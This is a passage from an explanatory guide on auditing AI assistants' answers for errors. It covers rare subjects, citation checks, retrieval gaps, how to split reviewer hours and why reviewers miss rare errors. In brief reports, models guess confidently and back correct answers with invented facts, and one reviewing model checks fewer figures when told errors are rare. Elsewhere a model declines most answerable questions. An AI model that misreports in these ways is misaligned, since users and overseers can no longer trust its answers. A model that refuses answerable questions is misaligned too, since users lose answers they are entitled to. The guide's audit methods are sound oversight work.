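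DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew.

### How often current models guess

Some current models decline much more often when they can't recall a fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) asks difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%, where the rate is

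wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Two models with the same accuracy can therefore give reviewers very different amounts of work. If both answer 60% of questions correctly, a model with a 4% hallucination rate answers 1.6% of all questions incorrectly, while a model with a 50% rate answers 20% incorrectly.

When models decline to answer, rarity also becomes a less useful trigger for checks. *Beyond Questions* (2026) divided subjects into three groups by popularity and measured what share of the facts about them each model produced and what share of its statements were correct. GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the facts for the least popular group and 39% for the most popular, but similar shares of its statements were wrong, at 24% and 21%. Even if nearly all of a team's questions concerned popular subjects, rarity would have a lift of only about 1.2. DeepSeek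 V3.2 got 49% and 37% of its statements wrong, so the lift could reach about 1.3.

The effect of rarity on accuracy also depends on the type of question. In *CommonWhy* (2026), which tests everyday reasoning about named subjects, OpenAI's o3 scored 67.9% on rare subjects and 68.5% on common ones. However, models sometimes supported a correct answer with invented facts, especially when the subject was rare. A reviewer who checks only the answer would miss these invented facts.

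### Measuring rarity

People outside the developer usually can't count how often a subject appeared in a model's training data, so a team needs a substitute. Wikipedia page views work well for well-known kinds of subject. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared page views with the probabilities that 22 models assigned to names and found an average correlation of 0.70. The team should count only views from before the model's training data ends. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) used this cutoff because a subject can become famous afterwards.

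Another way to measure how rare a subject is is to count the statements about it in Wikidata, a public database of facts. In specialised fields, a field-specific measure may work better, such as citations for academic papers. Different measures can rank subjects very differently. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found a correlation of only about 0.35 between page views and how often names appeared in Wikipedia's text. A team should test the measure it plans to use and keep to it.

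Search counts need the most care. Zhong and colleagues got 49.3 million results when they searched for "Is this tragic or comic" by H. White, a paper with no citations, because the title was short enough to match unrelated pages. They discarded the highest fifth of the counts at each citation level to limit this problem.

Names shared by several people cause similar mistakes. A lookup for an accountant called Michael Jordan will probably return the basketball player's page views, making the accountant look famous. The team should match each person to a unique record using an employer, a field or dates, and treat anyone it can't match as rare. Language models can help with matching but also make mistakes. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), two Claude models both matched seven pairs of names as the same researcher with high confidence. One pair, Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, were different people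 who shared coauthors.

### Setting the threshold and checking the answers

Suppose an assistant gives 6,000 answers about named people and companies in a month. The team groups the answers by their subjects' page views and checks 100 random answers from each group. Rare subjects take longer to check because reliable sources are harder to find.

| Monthly page views | Answers in the month | Wrong out of 100 checked | Minutes per check | Errors found per hour |
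|---|---|---|---|---|
| No page | 500 | 14 | 10 | 0.84 |
| Under 1,000 | 700 | 11 | 10 | 0.66 |
| 1,000–50,000 | 1,800 | 4 | 6 | 0.40 |
| Over 50,000 | 3,000 | 2 | 6 | 0.20 |

The base rate, weighted by band size, is 4.65%, and random checking finds about 0.41 errors an hour. A threshold of 1,000 views gives a trigger group of 1,200 answers with an error rate of about 12%, a lift of 2.6. Checking that group finds 0.74 errors an hour, so in a 40-hour budget it finds more errors than random checking if set-up takes less than about 18 hours. Raising the threshold to 50,000 would add a band where checking does no better than random checking.

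The pilot takes about 53 hours, so a team might spread it over several months. Even then, the threshold is uncertain. With 4 errors in 100 answers, the 95% interval for the third band's error rate runs from about 1.6% to 9.8%, so that band may deserve more attention than the table suggests.

After set-up, looking up page views costs almost nothing, so the main expense is the reviewers' time. A team can reduce that time by asking the assistant each question five more times and first reviewing the cases where its answers disagree, as DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays did. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, with 100 input tokens and 500 output tokens per repeat, this would cost about $0.13 per answer checked, or $156 for the group of 1,200. Repeating the question will not reveal an error that the model makes every time.

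A rarity check also misses errors about famous subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that LLaMA-3-8B, a small older model, answered 48% of questions about its most popular subjects wrongly. Some of these errors came from strong but misleading associations, and errors of this kind were more common for popular subjects than for obscure ones. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found fewer errors in a test about scientists when one of the two candidates was very famous, but GPT at its high setting still got 5.1% of those questions wrong, compared with 10.9% of the rest. The researchers attribute the errors to links between people and particular institutions, awards or fields, which a page-view count can't detect.

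Rare subjects are still worth testing as a trigger for errors when an assistant relies on memory and seldom declines to answer. If an assistant often declines, a team may do better to check only the rare-subject answers that state a specific name, date or number. If an assistant searches for its facts, errors may depend more on which documents are missing from the search index than on what the model remembers.

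## Checks for citations and for gaps in retrieval

Assistants that search for facts usually cite their sources, which a reviewer can look up. But a citation can be wrong in several ways, and a check that catches one kind of error may miss the others.

### Four kinds of citation error

Free Law Project is a non-profit that runs CourtListener, a free database of US court records. In November 2026 it published a table of common mistakes in AI-written legal work and what catches each one (Hicks). The adapted version below adds a category for wrong details and leaves out weak arguments, which aren't citation errors. The original table gives no times, so the minutes below are assumptions.

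| Error | What catches it | Minutes per citation | What slips through |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source doesn't exist | Automatic lookup, then a search by hand if the lookup finds nothing | Seconds, then 6 | An invented case with a real case's volume and page number |
| The source exists, but the details are wrong | Comparing names, date and court with the record | 1 | Mistakes in the database itself |
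| The source is real but doesn't support the claim | Reading the source | 8 | A claim that misses a limit set elsewhere in a long decision |
| The source is real but no longer valid | A citator, a service that tracks whether later decisions overturned or weakened a case | 1 | A reversal too recent for the citator to include |

CourtListener's Citation Lookup handles one citation at a time. Developers can submit a whole brief through a separate interface, which compares each citation with more than 18 million in the database and flags any it can't find. A match shows only that a case exists. US legal citations identify a case by volume, series and page, so an invented case may have the same numbers as a real one. The lookup will then find the real case, and someone has to notice that the names differ.

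Lawyers don't always know which of these checks their software performs. In August 2026, State Farm's lawyers admitted that eight of their filings cited seven cases that did not exist. One of the lawyers had used an AI tool built for legal work. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* reports that she mistakenly believed the tool was connected to the legal database Westlaw and checked its own citations. Before relying on a "citation check", a team can test it with one example of each error in the table.

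### Real references that fail and invented ones that pass

An odd format can make a real reference look invented. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. İlter withdrew that figure in November, in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), after a reader's question prompted a second audit.

The first audit had extracted the references from PDF files. Where the extraction lost the space after a DOI (a publication's permanent identifier), the program treated the next words as part of the DOI and couldn't find it. Other "references" were probably pieces of tables and captions. For the second audit, İlter read the reference lists from the papers' source files. Of the 9,012 references he could check, 13 (0.14%) were invented. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations that the first audit had flagged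 as phantoms, and nine were in papers from which it had extracted no citations.

The invented references, however, were mostly well formed. İlter calls nine of them "chimeric" because they combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One has the correct identifier for a real paper about a method called Self-Refine, but its authors are invented and "with GPT-4" has been added to the title. A program that only tests whether the identifier works would accept it. İlter's first automatic pass counted eight of the 13 invented references as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. A later comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine chimeric references.

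Even 0.14% may be too low, because İlter compared authors only for the 326 references that his program had not already accepted. A real title with false authors could have passed. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found a reference whose title and venue were correct but whose listed authors were all wrong.

Ready-made citation checkers raise many false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong details and invented sources.

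| Tool | Problems found, out of 33 | Sound references flagged, out of 71 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

About 32% of all the references had problems, and a reference flagged by HalRef was no more likely to have one than a reference picked at random. References flagged by the other tools were about 1.5 times as likely as a random pick to have a problem. The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problems came from one document. HalRef is designed for papers in one conference's format, which may explain some of its false alarms.

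### Invented references in scientific papers

Since 2025, several groups have measured how many invented references appear in scientific papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives. They searched for each title in two large databases, corrected titles that a program had extracted badly, and looked for those still unmatched in Google Scholar. Because some real references always fail such a search, they used the failure rate from before language models were widely used as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented.

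By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references in arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science, and 0.21% in the biology archive bioRxiv. It was 0.27% in PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical papers, and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers social science and law. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued through December.

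Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led another audit of PubMed Central, published in *The Lancet*. The University of Eastern Finland, which took part, reports that the team checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 invented ones in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

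One paper in 458 is about 0.2%. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with an invented reference had risen by at least 2 percentage points in every archive, roughly ten times as much. Different methods probably explain much of the gap. As Badalova and Mayr describe it, the *Lancet* audit checked only references with a DOI or PubMed number, so it missed invented references without one. It counted a reference as invented if the number belonged to a different work and the cited title could not be found anywhere. Zhao and colleagues could include references without a number, but their method can't identify which individual references are invented, and it would also count any other rise in titles that are hard to find.

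Conference papers show a similar rise. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives the shares as 0.28% of papers in 2024 and 2.59% in 2025. In *Testing Our Foundations*, people examined 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as invented. Three of the 30 were in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 were in its 2026 proceedings.

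Ordinary editorial reading removes few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

Invented references tend to occur in the same papers. Eleven of İlter's 13 were in two papers, where they made up about 2% of the references, or 14 times the overall rate. The *Lancet* team found a paper in which 18 of 30 references were invented. A reviewer who finds one invented reference should therefore check the others in the same document. That won't find most invented references, though, because Zhao and colleagues found that the increase came mainly from papers with a few invented references among many real ones.

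### The correction in Leiske v. Kidd

All these audits check whether a source exists, not whether it supports the claim. In the Delaware case Leiske v. Kidd, a lawyer dealt with false claims about the law by changing their punctuation.

Judge Lori Will described the events in a letter to the lawyers in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026), a case about the advance payment of legal fees. On January 27, 2026, the defendants pointed out invented citations, quotations and legal principles in the plaintiffs' brief. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer acknowledged that he had used an AI tool to revise the text and had not verified the citations. He filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements.

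For example, the corrected brief still cited Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp. to support the idea that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always have a financial stake aligned with it. The case is real, but it doesn't contain that idea; it concerns the use of company funds for personal benefit. Will wrote that the lawyer "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis".

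The account of the case was false, and the invented quotation was the easiest part to detect because a program can search a decision for the quoted words. Once the quotation marks were removed, only someone who read Perconti could find the error. When a reviewer reports a false quotation, the person correcting it should therefore reread the source and rewrite the claim, and a second person should check the new sentence as if it had never been reviewed.

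The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and did not penalise his firm, according to a Law360 report of November 16 quoted in Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. The firm already required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its AI ethics training. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer gave the citation check to a junior colleague and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the cases himself.

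### A batch of 200 citations

A hypothetical batch of 200 legal citations contains 24 errors: 4 invented cases, 6 with wrong details, 4 that later courts overturned, and 10 that don't support the claim they are cited for. As before, the times are assumptions.

Running the lookup and loading its results takes 20 minutes. The lookup fails to match 20 citations, and a reviewer spends 6 minutes searching for each. Of these, 3 are invented, 5 have wrong details, and the other 12 are correct but have an unusual format or are missing from the database.

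The reviewer removes the three invented cases and spends 2 minutes on each of the remaining 197, comparing the details and consulting a citator. This reveals the fourth invented case, which had a real case's page number. It also reveals another wrong detail and the 4 overturned cases. That leaves 192 cases to read at 8 minutes each.

| Stage | Citations | Minutes | Errors found | Errors per hour |
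|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, then search by hand | 200 | 140 | 8 | 3.4 |
| Details and validity | 197 | 394 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Reading for support | 192 | 1,536 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Whole batch | 200 | 2,070 | 24 | 0.7 |

The whole check takes 34.5 hours, nearly three quarters of it spent reading. The lookup barely reduces the reading, because almost all the cited cases exist. It finds a third of the errors in under two and a half hours, but a team that stops there will miss all ten unsupported claims.

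That advantage depends on few false alarms. If the lookup wrongly flagged 51% of sound citations, as RefChecker did, the reviewer would have to search for about 106 citations by hand. Finding all ten invented cases and wrong details would then take about 11 hours, and the reviewer would find 0.9 errors an hour instead of 3.4. With clean reference lists, İlter had to review only 3.6% of references by hand, so it is worth getting citations from the original document instead of a PDF.

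If a court requires a person to verify every citation, the reviewer must complete all the stages. Otherwise, a team can start by reading the citations that matter most to the argument. If 40 such citations contained 6 of the 10 unsupported claims, a reviewer would take 5.3 hours to read those 40 and would find about 1.1 unsupported claims an hour.

### Where retrieval breaks

An assistant may also give a wrong answer because its search failed. Most assistants that search an organisation's documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program splits the documents into passages and stores them in an index. When a question arrives, the program searches the index, ranks the results and gives the top few passages to a language model, which writes the answer.

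Imagine that an employee asks how many weeks of leave she gets when she adopts a child. The process can break at several points:

| Break | What went wrong | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Missing document | Nobody added the adoption policy to the index | No search finds the policy |
| Outdated version | The index has the old policy, with 12 weeks instead of 16 | The right title with an old date |
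| Failed search | The policy says "placement of a child", so a search for "adoption" misses it | The policy is in the index but not in the results |
| Poor ranking | The policy is 14th in the results, but the model gets only the first five passages | The policy is in the results but not in the passages |
| Partial evidence | The passages give the leave for birth parents and say that other terms apply to adoption | No figure for adoption in the passages, but one in the answer |

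In every case the employee may get a confident answer with a number of weeks in it, but the repairs are different. Improving the search won't help if the policy was never in the index, and adding the policy again won't help if the search can't find it.

### Testing whether the retrieved text is enough

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, devised a test to separate search failures from a model's failure to use what the search found. A question Q and retrieved text C pass if

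there is an answer A′ that is a plausible answer to Q, given the information in C

The test doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in and the text says only that he lives in Paris, the text is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text also says that he took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it is sufficient. Text that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory fails.

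Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the test to 115 difficult examples that people had labelled. It matched the human labels on 93% of them, and the detailed scores imply four false positives and four false negatives. The researchers used this automated test to study how models of the time behaved.

Models often answered when the text was insufficient, and they declined less often when they had retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% and 18.6%. Leading models still correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient text. The researchers believe this was mostly because the models had learned the answers in training. Some were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess.

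A failed sufficiency test is therefore a reason to review an answer, not proof that it is wrong. Suppose that an assistant answers 1,000 questions and the retrieved text is insufficient for 100 of them. A rater as accurate as Gemini 1.5 Pro would flag about 92 of those 100 and mistakenly flag about 58 of the other 900. If half of the 92 answers are wrong, reviewers who check all 150 flagged answers will find errors in at least 46, or about 31%.

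Outdated documents pass the test. An old policy that says "12 weeks" contains a plausible answer, and Joren and colleagues deliberately allow incorrect text to count as sufficient, so reviewers need to check the document's date separately.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on 1,000 questions with supportive, degraded, missing or misleading passages. To make the misleading passages, the researchers replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one. They expected the model to decline, although such a passage could be sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), explicitly telling these models to decline worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A team therefore can't rely on that instruction to protect users from old documents.

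### How often newer models decline

Many current models are much better at declining to answer. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on questions about satellite images, including 12 that the available evidence could not answer. Each model tried these 12 questions three times, and ten models declined in at least 30 of the 36 attempts, but Kimi K2.5 declined in 20 and Gemini 3 Flash in only 5. These models gathered evidence with image tools instead of searching documents, so a team still has to test its own assistant.

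Some of the same models declined too often. On 41 answerable questions that needed a map, GPT-6 Astra declined in 58.5% of attempts and was right in 98.0% of the rest. GPT-6 Sol declined in 8.1% and was right in 77.9% of the rest. Across all attempts, Astra was therefore right in about 41% and wrong in under 1%, while Sol was right in about 72% and wrong in about 20%. Reviewers would find far fewer errors in Astra's answers, but users would get less than half as many answers from it as from Sol.

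Partial evidence is harder to score. If the employee asks how many weeks she gets and how much she will be paid, and the documents cover only the weeks, the assistant should answer the first part and decline the second. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* therefore scores each part separately, whereas earlier tests gave one score per question. In the *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) tasks with contradictory passages, Claude Sonnet 4 noticed the contradiction every time and declined to answer, but many models relied on one source without comparing it with the others.

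### The retrieval check

A team can build the check in three parts:

1. Log what the system retrieved for each answer.
2. Flag answers that go beyond the retrieved text.
3. Plant questions whose source it has removed.

The log should contain the question, the search terms, the results in order, the date of each document and the exact passages the model received.

To flag answers, the team runs the sufficiency test on the question and passages, then has a language model look for support for each statement in the answer. One common score for the second step is

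supported statements / all statements in the answer

If the answer gives the employee 16 weeks at full pay and the passages support only the 16 weeks, the score is 1/2. The two results together show what to do next:

| | Answer supported | Answer not supported | Assistant declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sufficient | Check the document's date | The model misused the text: review | Declined without need |
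| Text insufficient | The two ratings may conflict: check a few | Probable guess: review first | Look for a missing document or a failed search |

Some systems try to prevent guesses. *MuninAI* (2026), a research assistant, must find a supporting sentence before it answers and can search again if the evidence is insufficient. Reviewers still have to check that the sentence is current and supports the claim.

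For the planted questions, the team picks facts found only in its own documents, so the model can't answer from memory. The team then copies the index, removes the source and any other page that repeats the fact from the copy, and asks each question with and without the source. It can check the log to see whether another page with the fact remained. *MuninAI* mentions KnowOrNot, a software library for testing questions that fall outside a system's documents.

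With 60 questions, the results might be:

| | Source present | Source removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 54 | 3 |
| Wrong answer | 2 | 15 |
| Declined | 4 | 42 |

Without the source, the assistant guessed 18 times out of 60 (30%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 20% to 43%). It also declined 4 questions it could have answered, so stricter instructions to decline might deprive users of some good answers. The team can test partial evidence by removing only the key passage from another set of documents, or put back an old version to see whether the assistant mentions its date.

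The planted questions don't show how often real questions lack a source. To find out, the team can take a random sample of logged questions and search the documents by hand. If 5% of 10,000 monthly questions have no source and the assistant answers a quarter of those wrongly, as it did in the test, users get about 125 such wrong answers a month. This estimate is rough because real questions without a source may be about subjects the organisation has never covered. The assistant may decline those more readily than a question about a policy whose neighbouring pages are still in the index.

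## Dividing the hours and revising the audit

A team with checks for long inputs, rare subjects, citations and missing documents will usually have more flagged answers than it has time to read. It has to decide how much time to spend on each trigger group, and later notice when that decision is out of date.

### A way to split the hours

The team can plan a month's review in five steps:

1. Check a random pilot from each trigger group and from the answers without a known trigger, and time the checks.
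2. Estimate each group's yield from its error rate and its minutes per check.
3. Set aside a fixed share of the hours, perhaps a quarter, for random answers without a known trigger.
4. Spend the other hours on the group with the highest yield, until its yield falls below the next group's or its answers run out.
5. Update the estimates every month.

An answer with two triggers should count in only one group, or the groups will add up to more than the month's output. The rule in step 4 counts every error, unlike Böhme and Paul's switching hybrid, which counts only new kinds of error.

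Pilots give rough estimates. If 4 of 30 answers in a group are wrong, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 5% to 30%. At 8 minutes a check, that is 0.4 to 2.2 errors an hour. Such a pilot can reveal that a trigger finds almost nothing, but it can't rank two groups with similar yields. The highest yield in a pilot is probably partly due to chance, so it will often drop once the full audit starts. A short run of correct answers isn't a reason to switch groups, since a group with many errors will sometimes produce one.

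The fixed share in step 3 means catching fewer errors now, but it protects the estimate of the base rate and can reveal triggers that nobody suspected. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) similarly audits tax returns that look likely to understate tax, and separately audits about 15,000 random returns a year. It uses the random audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, find new kinds of misreporting and train the system that scores returns for risk.

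Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different ways of choosing 600 returns a year:

| How the simulation chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Audits that found under $200 | Bias in estimated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% |
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% |
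| Highest predicted amount, with a random share of about 10% | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% |

The random share removed more than half of the bias and cost little, since the difference between $43.6 million and $41.3 million could be due to chance. A statistical model produced the estimates in the last two rows. Estimating from only the random returns avoids the bias in principle, but those estimates varied about two and a half times as much as estimates from 600 random audits. The simulation measures dollars per audit, so it doesn't show how many errors a reviewer would find per hour.

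### Recovering the base rate from a mixed sample

In the example month, suppose reviewers spend 30 hours on the trigger group and 10 hours on random answers outside it, ignoring set-up. As before, they check 225 answers in the group and find 27 errors. At 6 minutes each, they also check 100 answers outside it and find 1.4 errors on average. The total is about 28 errors, compared with 12 from 400 random answers.

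The trigger group supplies 69% of these checks but only 15% of the month's answers, so the base rate again comes from weighting the two error rates by group size:

0.15 × 12% + 0.85 × 1.41% = 3%

The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically strays from the truth. For this sample it is

√(0.15² × 0.12 × 0.88 / 225 + 0.85² × 0.0141 × 0.9859 / 100)

or about 1.05 percentage points, compared with 0.85 for 400 random answers. The weighting works only if the reviewers draw the 225 answers at random from the trigger group. If they pick the most suspicious ones, the 12% no longer describes the group.

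Nine tenths of the variance in the estimate comes from the 100 answers outside the group. There is a 24% chance that none of them is wrong, in which case the estimate falls to about 1.8%. Even then, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% for the error rate outside the group, and so about 4.3% for the base rate.

A team that cares most about the estimate would divide its hours differently. Neyman allocation, which dates from 1934, minimises the standard error. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, give a version for checks that take different lengths of time, in which the number of checks in a group is proportional to

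N × S / √c

where N is the number of answers in the group, c is the time per check and S is the standard deviation of the results. For answers that are either right or wrong, S is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the error rate. In the example month, Neyman allocation puts about 14 hours into the trigger group and 26 outside it:

| Plan for 40 hours | Errors found | Standard error of the base rate |
|---|---|---|
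| 400 random answers | 12 | 0.85 points |
| Neyman allocation: 14 hours in the group, 26 outside | 16 | 0.78 points |
| 30 hours in the group, 10 outside | 28 | 1.05 points |
| 40 hours in the group | 36 | No estimate possible |

Neyman allocation beats the random spot check on both measures here, but it finds far fewer errors than the plan with 30 targeted hours. It assigns reviewers to the groups where another check would reduce uncertainty most, which aren't always the groups where errors are common. A group in which every answer is wrong has an S of zero, so fifty checks there give the team no more information than one. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) describes a dataset in which people's verdicts did not vary within each of the five lowest-scoring groups, so further checks there could not have improved the estimate.

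The formula needs error rates that the team doesn't yet know. A pilot of 20 answers from outside the trigger group has a 75% chance of containing no errors. The team would then estimate S as zero, and the formula would assign no further checks to 85% of the month's answers. Morikawa and colleagues found that rules that treat a small pilot's estimates as exact can do more than ten times worse than their method, which allows for the pilot's uncertainty. A simpler precaution is to guarantee every group a minimum number of checks.

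Dividing the checks equally is a poor substitute when the groups differ greatly in size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a benchmark by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. The accuracy estimate was typically off by 4.6 percentage points with equal numbers from each group, 2.5 points with numbers proportional to group size, and 2.4 points with Neyman allocation. The gain from Neyman allocation was larger in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, where an approximate version had an average squared error about 84% as large as random sampling's, compared with 91% for equal or proportional numbers.

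Neyman allocation may not suit a team that wants to decide on a model update as soon as it has enough evidence. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that Neyman allocation can undersample the prompts that delay a safe decision.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Two reviewers who independently check the same answers can use capture and recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

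Suppose that Ana finds 20 errors and Ben finds 15, of which 10 are the same. Ben found half of Ana's errors, so he probably found about half of all errors, which makes 30 in total:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different errors, so about 5 remain. With so few errors, the total could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to about 36.

The calculation assumes that an error Ana notices is no easier for Ben to notice than any other, but usually some errors are obvious and others subtle. Suppose there are 40 errors. Everyone finds 20 of them, and each reviewer has a 25% chance of noticing each of the other 20. Ana and Ben each find about 25 errors, with about 21 in common, which implies a total of 29 or 30, about a quarter too low.

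The estimate is even lower when both reviewers follow the same triggers. If Ana and Ben each check the whole trigger group in the example month and find 90% of its errors, they find 162 each and share about 146. The formula gives 180, which is correct for the group. But the month contains 300 errors, and the 120 outside the group could not appear on either list. If Ana instead checks only citations and Ben only long inputs, they will share few errors and the estimate will be too high.

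A random spot check avoids this problem, because every error in the month has the same chance of entering the sample. If a spot check finds 12 errors and the targeted audit had already found 7 of them, the audit's recall is about 58%. With 180 errors found, that implies a total of about 309. But the 95% interval for recall runs from 32% to 81%, so the total is uncertain.

Pairing two language models is risky for this purpose. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses models to check product data, warns that even competent judges may make correlated errors. In *SciIntBench* (2026), two models judging responses about research integrity agreed with each other 96.3% of the time. In a human audit of 1,000 of those responses, each model agreed with the majority of three people only about 91% of the time. These figures come from different sets of responses, but the gap between them suggests that the judges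 share some mistakes.

### Why reviewers miss rare errors

Capture-recapture also shows that reviewers miss errors, and they probably miss a larger share when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and usually study it by asking people to find a target in an image. In a mock baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed targets four times as often when 1% of the images contained one as when 50% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

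*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", but they were no worse at telling targets from other objects. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may exaggerate the effect. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses of rare targets to mind wandering, based on an experiment with 60 people.

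Reading an answer for mistakes differs from searching an image, so these figures may not carry over to reviewers of AI output. If the effect does carry over, it hurts random spot checks more than targeted audits, and it biases the weighted estimate. For example, if reviewers notice 80% of errors in the trigger group but only 60% outside it, they would estimate the base rate at about 2.2% when it is 3%.

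The team can't rely on reviewers' confidence to reveal missed defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks and were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure.

Automatic reviewers also check less when they expect few errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had one model check figures in short briefs that another model had drafted from company filings. When Lijo told the reviewing model that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, versus none when it knew the true rate.

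### Planting known errors

One remedy is to mix known errors into the work. Airports do this by projecting fake weapons onto X-ray images of real bags, then telling the screener straight away when a weapon was fake.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea with students who searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary images contained a T. The students found more of these Ts, with no rise in false alarms, when the researchers added 50 images that all contained a T and showed its position after each response. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier set of experiments on seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

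The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had students look for both Ts and Os but planted only one of the two letters, detection of the other did not improve. Planting invented citations would therefore probably not help reviewers notice a missing exception. The team could instead plant real errors that were corrected in earlier months, in about the proportions in which they occurred.

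Planting errors takes time that reviewers could spend on real answers. In an eye-tracking experiment by Becker and colleagues, planted targets raised detection from 68.0% to 75.6%, a relative improvement of about 11%. But a quarter of the images in those sessions were planted. If reviewers gave up a quarter of their real answers for the same improvement, they would find about 17% fewer real errors in the same hours. Heavy planting makes sense when a missed error would do serious harm. Even then, a second reviewer is an alternative. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

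Planting a few errors is still worth the time because it measures how many errors reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20, the team can divide the reviewers' reported error rate by 0.6 to estimate the true rate. The 95% interval for that detection rate is about 39% to 78%, so the team should pool several months of results. It should also remove every planted error before anyone uses the answers.

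Feedback on every ordinary answer could make matters worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "absent" in experiments that gave feedback after each image, probably because the feedback mostly confirmed that there was nothing to find. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on planted images. They think the planted images worked by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback alone.

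### Several short reviews or one long one

Attention can fade quickly even when people know what to look for. In *Waved Through*, Voss describes Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiment, in which people watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps. Their detection rate fell by 10–15% within half an hour. Voss also cites a study of code reviews at Cisco in which reviewers found fewer defects after 60 to 90 minutes.

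Short reviews by several people may therefore find more than a long review by one. In *More Testers*, Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012) reused the two student experiments on scripted and exploratory testing to compare 79 students in two-hour sessions with 51 who had no time limit. The students without a limit took 9.9 hours and found 11.3 defects each, on average. When the researchers pooled the results of five randomly chosen students from the two-hour sessions, a total of 10 hours' work, they counted 19.3 different defects on average, or 71% more.

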